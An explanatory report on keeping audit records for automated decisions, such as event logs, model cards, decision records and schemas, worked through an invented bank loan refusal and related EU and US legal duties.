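# Audit records for AI decisions: model cards, knowledge-graph logs and factor graphs

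## What is an audit record of an AI decision?

An audit record of an AI decision is the material from which a later reader can find out what a system decided, which model it used, what information went into the decision and why the outcome followed. Organisations have long recorded their decisions, and most business software already logs its own activity. AI makes this record-keeping harder because part of the decision happens inside a *model*, a program that developers fit to past data and whose workings even they may find hard to follow. When a model scores a loan application, it returns a number without the reasons a loan officer could be asked to give.

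The model often does not make the final decision. A person may make it using information that software selected, summarised or ranked, as the trade publication TechTarget points out. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) treats an automated decision as a process with human and technical parts, which begins when an organisation commissions a system and continues through the effects of its decisions. On that view, an audit record has to cover more than the model.

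### A constructed example: application A-17

Suppose someone asks a bank for a loan, and the bank's system files the request as application A-17. The system retrieves three facts about the applicant: a missed payment, a high ratio of debt to income, and a stable job. From these, a model calculates a 0.25 chance of default (failure to repay). A rule requires the system to refuse any application with a chance above 0.20. The refusal appears on a clerk's screen, and the clerk confirms it.

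An *event log* is a time-ordered list of what a system did, which the system writes automatically. An ordinary log of A-17 might hold five lines:

| Time | Component | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Retrieval service | Query for A-17; 3 items returned |
| 10:02:12 | Credit model | Score 0.25 |
| 10:02:12 | Rule engine | Score above 0.20; refuse |
| 10:02:23 | Clerk's account | Refusal confirmed |
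| 10:02:24 | Letter service | Notice sent |

These lines show the order of events, and that somebody using the clerk's account approved the refusal eleven seconds after the rule produced it. The log records the number of items, three, but not their content, so nobody can use it to check whether the missed payment belonged to this applicant or to someone with the same name. It also omits the model's version, which matters if the bank retrained the model a week later. It doesn't show who chose the figure of 0.20, whether that figure was in force on the day, or whether the clerk saw the three facts or only the word "refuse" and a button.

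*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes the same weakness in a log of database calls that records each call but omits the query and the data returned. Such a log covers the action, but no one can reconstruct the action from it. TechTarget similarly distinguishes an audit trail, which shows that a step took place and who approved it, from a decision trail, which also preserves the evidence, the software's output and what the human reviewer saw.

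Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that an ordinary event log is enough when inspection or the mechanical application of an agreed rule can settle the matter. The comparison of 0.25 with 0.20 is an example. Neither method can settle whether this applicant is likely to default, because the evidence points both ways. The bank chose to use a model's estimate in place of a judgment, and the five lines don't preserve that choice or the material behind the estimate.

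### Records of the model, the events and the reasons

Three kinds of record bear on A-17, and a separate line of technical work proposes a form for each.

The proposed form for a record about the model is the *model card*, a structured document that sets out a model's intended use, test results and known limits. The card might show, for example, that nobody had tested the credit model on self-employed applicants. The same card covers A-17 and every other application the model scored, so it cannot show what happened in any one of them.

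A record of the events is a log, and the proposal here is to keep the log as a *knowledge graph*, which stores facts as typed links between named things so that a reader can query the links. One link might run from the score of 0.25 to the payment file that the model used, and another from that file to the agency that supplied it. These links give the *provenance* of the score, meaning the things, activities and people that produced it. Nian and colleagues note that an ordinary trace shows what each step did but not what the step relied on, so an auditor has to infer the connections.

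The proposed form for recording the reasons is a *factor graph*, a diagram of a probability calculation with one node for each variable and one for each factor that links variables. A factor graph of A-17 would show how the missed payment, the debt ratio and the job each entered the estimate. It can record the reasons only to the extent that the bank's system actually calculates that way. If someone drew the diagram afterwards to fit a different kind of model, it would be a conjecture about that model.

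It would also cover only the reasons in the calculation. The threshold, the authority of whoever set it and the clerk's part in the outcome are reasons for the refusal too. They belong in a *decision record*, which documents one particular decision: the question, the material, the rule, the outcome, its limits and how to challenge it. Brandes distinguishes this record from model cards and provenance, which the record may cite as evidence but which do not document a particular decision.

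An audit record needs to cover more than the model because, as Cobbe and colleagues argue, faults often originate outside it, in the purpose an organisation uses it for or in the assumptions of the people around it. If the bank had set the 0.20 threshold for credit cards and somebody then applied it to home loans, even the fullest model card would not reveal the mistake. Cobbe and colleagues also describe "unwitting opacity", in which the people responsible for a system fail to record such organisational facts because it does not occur to them that anyone will need them.

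### Who reads the record

What counts as a good account depends on who receives it. Cobbe and colleagues take this point from Bovens's work on accountability, which distinguishes accounts to courts, to auditors and regulators, to professional peers and to individuals, among others. They also warn that an organisation can hide a decision by disclosing too much about it, or in a form that the reader cannot use. A-17 has at least five readers to consider.

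*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes people who contest a decision because they think it is incorrect from people who accept the decision as correct but seek *recourse*, a way to get a better result. If someone else with the same name missed the payment, the applicant wants to show this and have the refusal overturned. If she missed it herself, she would rather know whether paying down her debt would bring the score below 0.20. Contesting concerns a past decision, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes, and facts that don't explain the decision can still help with it. If the bank had kept an error range for the score, say 0.15 to 0.35, the applicant could argue that the model had not clearly placed her above the threshold.

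An internal reviewer at the bank has a more practical question: "How did this answer happen?" The wording comes from *The AI Audit Trail* by ISACA, a professional body for information-systems auditors. The reviewer wants to know who or what started the request, which data the system fetched, and whether it had permission to fetch them. Even an accurate score can be based on a file the system was not allowed to open.

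An outside auditor is more likely to test a claim about many decisions, such as "a clerk reviews every refusal". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that such a claim can't be checked until it specifies its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes them. The bank's claim specifies none of these. For example, "reviews" could mean that the clerk opened the file or only that a button was pressed from the clerk's account. For a single action, Nian and colleagues say the auditor has to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. If the log lacks a field needed to apply the policy, the auditor should report that compliance is undecidable, not that the policy was breached.

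A court asks for the grounds on which the bank acted at the time. Brandes cites the rule in United States administrative law that judges review an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and treat reasons supplied later with suspicion. That rule governs public agencies, and a private bank may face different ones, but the same reasoning applies. If the bank first writes down its reasons after the applicant complains, they may well be accurate, but a reader cannot tell them from a rationalisation.

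An incident investigator deals with larger-scale problems, such as when the bank finds that a faulty data feed attached other people's missed payments to forty applications. The investigator needs to find the step at which the error entered and every decision that depended on it. This requires stored inputs and exact versions, so that someone can run A-17 again, and a trace of any failed attempts and retries. Nian and colleagues find that current tools for agents seldom represent retries and approvals as identifiable phases.

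### Explanation and justification

Several of these readers ask "why?", which can be a request for an explanation or for a justification. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a definition in which an *explanation* tells how the system arrived at its prediction, while a *justification* tells why anyone should believe that the prediction is correct. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives justification a wider sense that includes legal, procedural and social norms. Here, an explanation tells how a result came about, and a justification, in Górski's wider sense, tells why it is acceptable.

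An explanation of A-17 would show how the model got from the three facts to 0.25, and how the rule then led to the refusal. A justification would have to defend the use of those facts, the reliability of the estimate and the choice of 0.20 as the cut-off, and show that the credit policy allowed a refusal on that basis. The bank could have either without the other. Górski gives the example of a technical explanation stating that an age of 55 contributed 40 per cent towards a rejection. That statement might be entirely accurate, but it would not settle whether a lender may count age in that way.

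Górski concludes that technical explanations alone may formally comply with transparency rules while doing the consumer little good, and that a right to explanation should therefore include a legal justification. The argument, based on an analysis of EU law and experience of building explainable systems, is persuasive about what an applicant needs, but it gives no reason to drop the explanation. A capable writer can find respectable grounds for nearly any refusal. *Explaining Explanations in AI* warns that an organisation may offer a rational-looking basis for a decision to discourage people from contesting it, or may attribute the decision to a more acceptable feature than the one that produced it. If a bank's letter blames the applicant's debt ratio when a missed payment made the difference, only a sound explanation of the decision will show that the letter is wrong.

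### Terms for judging a record

Five terms describe the ways in which a record of A-17 might be good or bad.

*Integrity* means that nobody has altered the entries in the log since the system wrote them. If an employee changed the score from 0.19 to 0.25 after a complaint, the log would no longer have integrity.

*Completeness* means that the log contains everything that should be in it. Suppose the system had also retrieved a fourth fact, a loan the applicant repaid early, but had not logged it. The log would be incomplete even if no one had altered the existing entries, which is why Zhao insists on testing completeness separately from integrity.

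*Adequacy* means the record is specific enough for a reader to explain the decision, see how far it reaches, repeat it and challenge it. A record that reads "refused under credit policy" is inadequate even if it is true. This definition follows Brandes, who adds that a reader may be unable to repeat a decision that depended on someone's judgment, and that an adequate record then states this.

*Record fidelity* means that the record's description of the decision is true. Even a detailed record lacks fidelity if it names the clerk as the person who confirmed the refusal when a script was confirming refusals through the clerk's account. Nian and colleagues use the same phrase for the share of required fields that survive for each logged action, which can be 100% even when the record is false.

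*Faithfulness* is the part of record fidelity that concerns the computation. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what drove the model's output. Suppose the record lists the missed payment as the main reason for the score. If the model would still have returned 0.25 without it, the explanation is unfaithful. The usual test is an *intervention*, which means removing the missed payment from the input, running the model again and checking whether the score changes.

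None of the five requires the refusal to have been right. An adequate and true record of a bad decision lets a reviewer find the mistake.

### Demand and standards

Demand for such records has grown with the spread of *agents*, systems in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling other software. A-17 passed through a fixed sequence of steps, but an agent might choose which files to open and which tools to use, and so leave a much longer path to reconstruct. In May 2026, researchers, AI developers and government institutes met in Singapore for the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The resulting consensus includes ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One is auditability, which means that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions while it runs and afterwards.

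Under the accompanying guidance, developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. They should also record traces of the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. In A-17, that last item would mean recording how the missed payment affected the decision, which the ordinary log does not do. The guidance includes legibility, whether people can understand the agent's conduct, as a separate principle from auditability. Regulators have moved in the same direction, and the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events. This is good evidence that experts and governments want audit records, but not that deployed systems keep them. Nian and colleagues judge that most deployed agent systems could not yet support confident answers about what happened, whether it complied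 with policy and who was responsible.

No adopted standard combines a model card, a knowledge-graph log and a factor graph. The closest documents each cover part of this combination, and all were unfinished in September 2026. A July 2026 draft from NIST, the United States standards institute, covers documentation of datasets and models and, as Zhao reports, leaves whole systems to future work. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, an international standard at the final-draft stage, describes requirements and an information model for logging events. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the European standards bodies, also covers logging and carries a warning that it is not yet a European Standard. A bank that wanted all three records for A-17 would have to link them itself. It would at least need to put the same model identifier on the card, in the log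 entry for the score and on the factor graph, so that a reader could tell that all three concern the model that produced the 0.25.

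## What must the record of one decision contain?

The law already specifies some of what the bank must keep about A-17 and some of what it must tell the applicant. These duties come from separate provisions that are currently poorly coordinated.

### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

Most record-keeping rules in the EU's AI Act apply only to *high-risk* systems. Credit scoring is one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, according to the compliance site ComplianceHub.Wiki, so the bank's model would normally count as high-risk. The Act also distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system or puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses it. A bank that uses a credit model it built itself would be both.

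*Article 12*, published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must capture events that help people notice when the system becomes risky or changes substantially, and events that help the provider and the deployer monitor it. These aims concern the behaviour of the system as a whole, and the article makes no provision for explaining a single decision to the person affected, such as an applicant refused by a bank.

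Article 12 specifies the contents of the log for only one application, remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. That log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. No such list exists for credit scoring, so the bank could argue that the five-line log of A-17 satisfies Article 12, although it contains none of the three facts.

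*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) notes that Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. Under *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a provider that is a financial institution keeps its logs with the documents it must hold under financial services law. The Act also requires technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its minimum contents. These contents describe the system's design, data and testing, so they belong with the model card and would be the same for every applicant.

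Article 86 of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*) lets a person affected by an individual decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 does not specify the grounds for a challenge or where to send one.

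### The right applies before the duty to log

Article 86 took effect with much of the Act on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) had postponed the logging, retention and documentation duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to its recitals, it did so because technical standards and national authorities were late. The two logging standards, ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, are still drafts.

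The amendment did not change Article 86. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, confirms that obligations the amendment does not address keep their original dates. For sixteen months, the applicant can therefore demand an explanation from a bank that has no duty under the Act to log the events behind the decision.

However, the right to an explanation may be weaker than the dates suggest. The amended Article 111(2) exempts operators of high-risk systems already in service before Chapter III of the Act applies, unless someone later changes the design significantly. Chapter III contains the duties postponed to December 2027, so every credit model in use today predates them. On a literal reading, Article 86 would therefore bind almost nobody at present. But the recitals describe the exemption as a grace period that spares providers additional requirements and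 certification, so a court might limit the exemption to those and uphold the right to an explanation.

### What a lender must already explain

The applicant may not need Article 86. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides such a right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that the GDPR may limit the new right's practical effect.

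In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted this GDPR right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

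If the bank retrains its model and keeps only the new version, it can no longer establish what procedure it applied in the case of A-17. The right concerns decisions made solely by automated means, so the bank might reply that a clerk decided. Its own log would be evidence against this, because the clerk confirmed the refusal eleven seconds after the rule produced it.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, so a lender could not simply reply "Your score was 0.25 and our limit is 0.20", even though that accurately describes how the rule engine reached its result. The lender must also keep the information it used to evaluate a consumer's application for 25 months, far longer than the AI Act's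 minimum for logs.

### From a whole process to one record

None of these laws specifies a record format. Cobbe, Lee and Singh offer a method called *reviewability* for deciding what to record. They divide an automated decision process into four stages (commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation) and ask which records a reviewer would need from each. For A-17, the commissioning records would show the loans for which the bank bought or built the model. The model-building records would cover the training data and tests, and the decision-making records would cover the three facts, the score and what the clerk saw. The investigation records would add any complaint and the bank's response.

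Each record must be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the person who has to use it. Cobbe and colleagues leave the format to later guidance. A reviewer who follows their method usually has to collect the history of A-17 from several places, some of which may have changed owner or purpose since the refusal.

Brandes, an independent researcher, wants readers to be able to understand a decision from one record, which the deciding authority writes when it decides. The record can cite files held elsewhere, but it should make clear which ones matter. Brandes bases the record's contents on the four uses behind the definition of adequacy: explaining the decision, bounding it (working out what anyone may rely on it for), re-deriving it and challenging it.

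These uses lead to ten questions. Brandes justifies each question by imagining a record that answers only the other nine and asking which use has become impossible. If A-17's record omitted what the refusal does *not* establish, a colleague in the bank's mortgage department could read "refused" as "known bad debtor", and nothing in the record would correct the mistake.

The argument is sensible, but it doesn't prove that these ten questions are the right ones. Brandes wrote them with an earlier Brandes schema in mind, accepts that other lists are possible, and has not yet tested whether readers do better with such a record than with an ordinary one.

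### A record for A-17

The table below gives the ten questions in simplified wording, the uses each one serves, and an invented answer for the loan refusal.

| Question | Needed to | Record for A-17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What did someone assert, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The bank's lending system proposed on 14 September 2026 that the bank refuse A-17, a request for a personal loan of €8,000. |
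| 2. Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound | A missed payment and a high debt ratio count against the applicant; a stable job counts in her favour. The model's estimate has an error range of 0.15 to 0.35. |
| 3. What material did the decision rest on? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The missed payment, from the credit agency's file; the debt ratio and the job, from the application form; a score of 0.25 from credit model version 4.1. |
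| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | The rule engine selected refusal. A clerk confirmed it at 10:02:23, having seen the score but not the three facts. |
| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Personal loan policy, version 7: refuse if the estimated chance of default exceeds 0.20. The credit committee set this figure. 0.25 exceeds it. |
| 6. What status resulted, and where and how long does it hold? | All four uses | Refused, for this loan and this amount. The applicant may apply again at any time. |
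| 7. What does the status not establish? | Bound | That the applicant will default, that she is unsuitable for other products, or that the missed payment is hers. Nobody checked the match beyond her name. |
| 8. What must stay true for the status to hold? | Bound, challenge | The agency's file must belong to this applicant. If the agency corrects it, the bank must calculate the score again. |
| 9. Can someone re-derive the decision, and what can they not repeat? | Re-derive | Yes, from the saved inputs, model version 4.1 and policy version 7. Nobody can repeat the clerk's judgment. |
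| 10. On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | Challenge | |

The answer to question 10 is blank. A *schema* is a machine-readable description of a record's required fields and the kind of value each may hold. *Validation* automatically checks a record against its schema. Brandes's schema, the Disposition Record Kernel, requires a section on challenges but sets no minimum length for its text. If the bank put this record into that format and left the text empty, the record would pass validation. The applicant might be able to prove within a day that the missed payment belongs to someone with the same name, but not know where to send the proof.

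Other answers in the table are uncomfortable for the bank. The clerk did not see the facts, nobody checked the match, and the lower end of the error range falls below the threshold. A bank that wanted to protect itself would be tempted to give vaguer answers.

### What a program can check

Brandes separates four properties of a decision record. *Conformance* means that the right fields exist, are filled in, and do not contradict each other, all of which a program can check without understanding the rule. *Adequacy* has to be judged by a reader, because a program cannot tell a specific answer from a stock phrase that would fit any decision. Checking *record fidelity* requires evidence from outside the record. The *merits* are whether the decision was right, and a record can have the other three properties even when the decision was wrong.

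Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records, each copy with one deliberate defect, to show how little schema validation detects. The records concerned a disputed label in a dataset, permission to publish a photograph, and a change to a clinical-trial registry. Validation rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required property. It accepted the other 113, in which Brandes had emptied an answer, deleted a field that a particular domain needs, or made two parts of the record inconsistent.

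The pattern follows from the schema's rules and Brandes's choice of defects. A different mix of defects would change the share of rejected copies, so, as Brandes acknowledges, 51 out of 164 is not an estimate of how well validation works on real records. A better demonstration is the emptiest record that the schema accepts. All 19 fields that carry answers to the ten questions are blank, so the record identifies no rule, no reason for the outcome and no way to object.

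Three further checks close some of these gaps. One looks for the fields that a domain requires, and another looks for blanks in the 19 answers. The third tests whether parts of the record agree, for example whether it lists the evidence its rule depends on. It also flags records created more than 24 hours after the decision, because courts are suspicious of reasons supplied later. Together the checks caught every defect that Brandes had planted, but this was guaranteed because Brandes designed both the checks and the defects.

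The checks do not catch boilerplate. The five example records distributed with Brandes's own schema pass every check, yet all five use identical text to explain how to challenge a decision, even though one concerns a label dispute and another the admission of a piece of software. The bank could fill its blank with "contact the responsible department" and pass.

The checks also don't catch lies. In the dataset case, the people labelling an item had split two to one. Brandes rewrote the record to make them unanimous, and the false version passed all four checks and read as adequate. Only an outside source, such as the labelling platform's log, could expose it. For A-17, the equivalent would be the credit agency's record of the file it sent.

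A wrong decision is easier to detect. Brandes constructed a truthful record in which a system flagged a change to a clinical trial as important because it came after enrolment began, although the dates in the record put it before. Generic checks missed the error, but a reader who applies the stated rule to the listed dates gets a different result and can find in the record where to send an objection. This case is the strongest argument for question 9 because, as long as the record is true, the reader needs neither access to the system nor trust in the organisation.

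Organisations may not write true records. Brandes cites Chappidi and colleagues' survey of 100 practitioners who keep records for accountability. Most who had seen record-keeping change their organisation called the change positive, but some described colleagues who timed or worded entries favourably, or falsified them. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

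### Real statements of reasons

Brandes wrote all the records in those tests, so the tests can't show whether the ten questions are useful for records other people designed. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a better test. It requires hosting services to give users a statement of reasons when restricting a post or an account, and online platforms must also submit their statements to a public database.

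The database's schema has 35 fields. By Brandes's grading, they can fully record what material the decision rested on, who or what decided, under which rule, and with what result. They can partly record what someone originally asserted and what the restriction does not establish. For the last of these, the schema has only an optional yes-or-no field that a platform can use to indicate that content broke its terms without being illegal.

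The public version of the statement, the only one Brandes examined, has no dedicated field for why the matter was open to doubt, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could re-derive the decision, or how to challenge it. The Act does require platforms to include information about redress in the version they send to the user.

Platforms could supply the missing answers in free text. To check whether they do, Brandes drew 25 statements from 25 platforms by a fixed random procedure, 23 of them from a single day. Only two statements touched on any of the four missing answers in free text. In one, the platform called a user "suspected" of posting prohibited content, which signals some doubt. In the other, the platform told a host how to get a restriction lifted. None of the 25 mentioned a way to challenge the decision.

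Platforms also made poor use of the fields that do exist. One is for explaining why the content fell under the rule, and Brandes had expected most platforms to fill it in properly. In 18 of the 25 statements, no free text gave such a reason, and under a stricter reading of what counts as a reason, the number was 24. The one statement that met the stricter reading concerned a browser extension that a platform removed for requesting two named permissions it did not use. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another copied the date of the decision into the field for the date of the content, and stated that it had done so to upload the form.

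The sample is tiny compared with a database of more than 4.7 billion statements. A language model graded it and the author checked the grades, with no independent human coder. The difference between 18 and 24 shows how much the result depends on what the grader counts as a reason. The study can't support a claim about platforms in general, but its examples show that a required field does not guarantee an answer. A regulator who wants lenders to give useful reasons for loan refusals would have to read some of those reasons.

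### Schemas for records that software writes

People won't write ten careful answers by hand for every automated decision, but a bank's software already holds much of the material. Solozobov addresses the problem that this material is stored in separate places. The software that runs a model logs the score and the model version, the rule engine logs which rule fired, and monitoring tools log which services called each other. Governance frameworks list what to record but provide no data format. Solozobov surveyed more than 25 existing formats and found none that covered all of this for a single decision.

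The proposed remedy, the Decision Event Schema, has ten required top-level fields and six main groups of fields. For A-17, the decision context group would hold the three facts, and the decision logic group would identify the model and the policy that produced the refusal. The boundaries group would cover the other systems involved, such as the credit agency's data feed, and the quality indicators would include the error range. The fifth group would record any human intervention, here the clerk's confirmation, and the sixth would record the time, with cryptographic evidence for it.

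Solozobov chose the groups by asking how records deteriorate in practice. Definitions go out of date, fields change meaning between software versions, and logging gradually stops covering parts of the system. In lending, the bank also may not learn for years whether someone like the A-17 applicant would have repaid, and it never learns this about the people it refuses.

This schema would supply most of the answers to questions 3, 4 and 5 without anyone typing them, but none of its six groups is specifically for what the decision does not establish or how to challenge it. Solozobov acknowledges that, for a model without explicit rules, the schema records the authorisation around the output and not the model's internal reasoning. Brandes's schema does provide for limits and challenges, but its list of evidence types has no entry for model output, so Brandes had to record one as a "system event".

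Nian and colleagues set questions for auditors about compliance and responsibility, but the applicant would not learn from them how to object. Brandes reports a similar gap in TRACE, Chang and Chang's schema for the reasoning of AI agents. TRACE has fields for claims, evidence and facts that would defeat a claim, but none for how long a resulting status lasts or where to contest it. Designers of records for machines seem to think mainly of the auditor. The person affected needs a few more sentences, which somebody at the bank has to write.

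Cost limits how much any of these schemas can collect. Solozobov proposes three levels of record: timestamps for every event, fuller context for a sample of events that cross some threshold, and complete evidence for high-stakes decisions. A loan refusal would presumably belong in the top level, and the approval of a small card payment in the bottom one. Solozobov estimated from published benchmarks that existing tamper-evident logs could handle such records at the speed of production systems. The estimate supports the design's feasibility, but Solozobov reports no deployment results. Like Brandes's work, the proposal comes from one independent researcher.

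### The conflict with privacy

A fuller record puts more personal data in more places, which can conflict with data protection law. The GDPR limits organisations to the data they need for a purpose (*data minimisation*) and in many cases gives people a right to have their data erased. The conflict is worst for logs that nobody can alter. Solozobov notes this about a design that stores decisions on a blockchain, a shared ledger from which no one can delete an entry. The designers have to keep some of the data outside the chain.

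Apart from its provisions on detecting bias and on supervised testing, the amended AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. Article 19's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. The right to erasure does not apply to data that an organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim, and the record of a disputed loan refusal could easily fall under either exception.

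Much of the conflict disappears if the bank records only what the decision used. If the model received a record of one missed payment, it would be hard to justify keeping a copy of the agency's whole file, with ten years of payments. The bank's record needs to include the missed payment, its date and its source. Leaving these out for privacy would protect the bank more than the applicant, who then couldn't show that the payment belongs to someone else.

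Another option is to store a *hash*, a short code calculated from the data that changes if the data change. One format for clinical AI in Solozobov's survey stores patients' identifiers this way. An auditor could later use a hash of the agency's file to confirm that a surviving copy is the one the model used. A hash protects much less when the data have few possible values, because anyone could calculate the codes for "missed payment: yes" and "missed payment: no" and see which one matches.

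Once the bank deletes the underlying data, nobody can run A-17 again. The answer to question 9 would then be, for example, that the bank deleted the inputs on a certain date under its retention policy. That answer is accurate but of little help to an investigator who discovers the faulty data feed a month later, so the retention period needs to be based on how long such errors usually take to be found.

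Different readers can also receive different versions, as users and the public do under the Digital Services Act. Brandes leaves open which of the ten answers a public version must keep. If the missed payment belongs to a stranger with the same name, giving even the applicant an unredacted record of A-17 would disclose part of that stranger's credit history. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

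## What does a standardised model card add?

The decision record for A-17 gives only the credit model's version number, 4.1. A reader needs the model card to learn what the bank built that version for, how well it performed in tests and where it tends to fail. How much the card adds depends on which fields its form includes and whether anyone filled them in.

### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a one- or two-page document to accompany a released model. Until then, people often discovered systematic errors only after a model was in use and had harmed someone. The paper cites commercial recognition systems that failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on groups including darker-skinned women.

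The proposed card has nine sections. The table describes them, with invented entries for the bank's credit model.

| Section | Contents | Credit model version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | The bank's risk team, March 2026 |
| Intended use | Main uses and users; uses outside the model's scope | Personal loans up to €10,000; not home loans |
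| Factors | Groups and conditions that may affect performance | Age, sex, type of employment |
| Metrics | Performance measures and decision thresholds | Share of reliable borrowers refused at a threshold of 0.20 |
| Evaluation data | The data used in the tests | 10,000 past loans with known outcomes |
| Training data | The same for training, where the developer can disclose it | 80,000 earlier loans |
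| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Results by age, by sex, and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Ethical risks and how the developer handled them | Postcode left out, because it can stand in for ethnicity |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining warnings | No tests on self-employed applicants |

The version number lets a reader match a known fault to the right version of the model. The list of out-of-scope uses is inspired by warning labels on food and toys. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a developer may be unable to describe the training data in full, and they don't expect a card to reveal proprietary methods.

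"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also lists people affected by a model among the card's readers, and suggests that they could use the card to pursue remedies. The A-17 applicant could do so only if the bank published the card or sent it to her.

### Why the results are broken down by group

An average can hide a failure that affects only some people. Suppose the bank tests version 4.1 on its 10,000 past loans and finds that the model would have refused 11 per cent of the borrowers who repaid. The figure is 10 per cent among borrowers aged 30 or over and 20 per cent among younger ones. Because only a tenth of the borrowers are under 30, their higher rate raises the average by only one percentage point.

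Mitchell and colleagues cite precedents from other industries. Car makers introduced crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. In 1998, the US drug regulator began requiring clinical-trial results by age, race and gender.

Results for single characteristics can miss a problem that affects a combination of them. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a lawsuit that Emma DeGraffenreid and other plaintiffs lost against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women, because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. For the same reason, the bank's card should report results for young women as well as for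 women and for young people.

Breaking down results by group requires data on who belongs to each group. A bank that doesn't record its customers' ethnicity can't calculate error rates by ethnicity, and guessing from names or photographs would create new errors. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using labels that people chose for themselves or, failing that, labels clearly marked as someone else's perception.

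### NIST's draft standard

Mitchell and colleagues meant their sections as suggestions that developers could adapt. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) set out a more formal template for NIST in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. The agency calls the document a "zero draft", which it will pass to standards bodies as a proposal for a voluntary standard. NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and describes the next revision as "possibly final".

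The model template has eight main fields: identifying descriptors, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only the identifying descriptors are compulsory, so a document that only identified the bank's credit model would conform to the basic template.

A more detailed default profile recommends that developers describe the intended use and report evaluation results. It makes out-of-scope uses and results by group optional, although these parts of the original card would help most with A-17. A version identifier is also optional for a model that nobody outside the organisation can use, but the card must contain enough information to identify the model.

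The template deliberately requires little because it has to suit every kind of model and organisation. Amironesei and Dunietz let anyone write a profile that makes optional fields compulsory. A banking regulator could write a profile for lenders that requires results by group, and a card without those results would not conform to it.

The draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). This excludes even the filters that developers often supply with a model. The draft leaves out whole systems because NIST considers their documentation too immature to standardise. In comments on an earlier outline, the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, asked for clearer guidance on systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

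For A-17, the draft's definition of the model excludes the rule engine, the clerk's screen and the 0.20 threshold. The original model card has a place for decision thresholds. Under the NIST template, the bank could add an extra field for its threshold but isn't required to.

### The EU and Virginia forms

The EU has a separate Model Documentation Form for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The form is part of a voluntary 2025 code of practice and is mainly meant to inform regulators and companies that build on a model. It would not apply to the bank's credit model, because that model performs a single task.

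The *AI Model Card* template from Virginia's Office of Data Governance and Analytics (ODGA) covers more of the surrounding process than NIST's. It includes fields for who the system affects, when a human must review its output, and the results of fairness tests. Under the heading "Individual Decision Explanation", it has a field for feature contribution scores, which measure how much each input raised or lowered a result. For A-17, they might show that the missed payment raised the estimated chance of default by 0.09.

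One card covers every application, so the bank could use this field for a worked example or the name of the scoring method. The scores for A-17 would have to go in A-17's own record.

### From the record to the card

A reader can use the version number in A-17's record to find the card for version 4.1, which gives the intended use as personal loans up to €10,000. A-17 was a request for a personal loan of €8,000, so the bank used the model as intended. If the request had been for a home loan, comparing the record with the card would have revealed a misuse that neither document shows alone.

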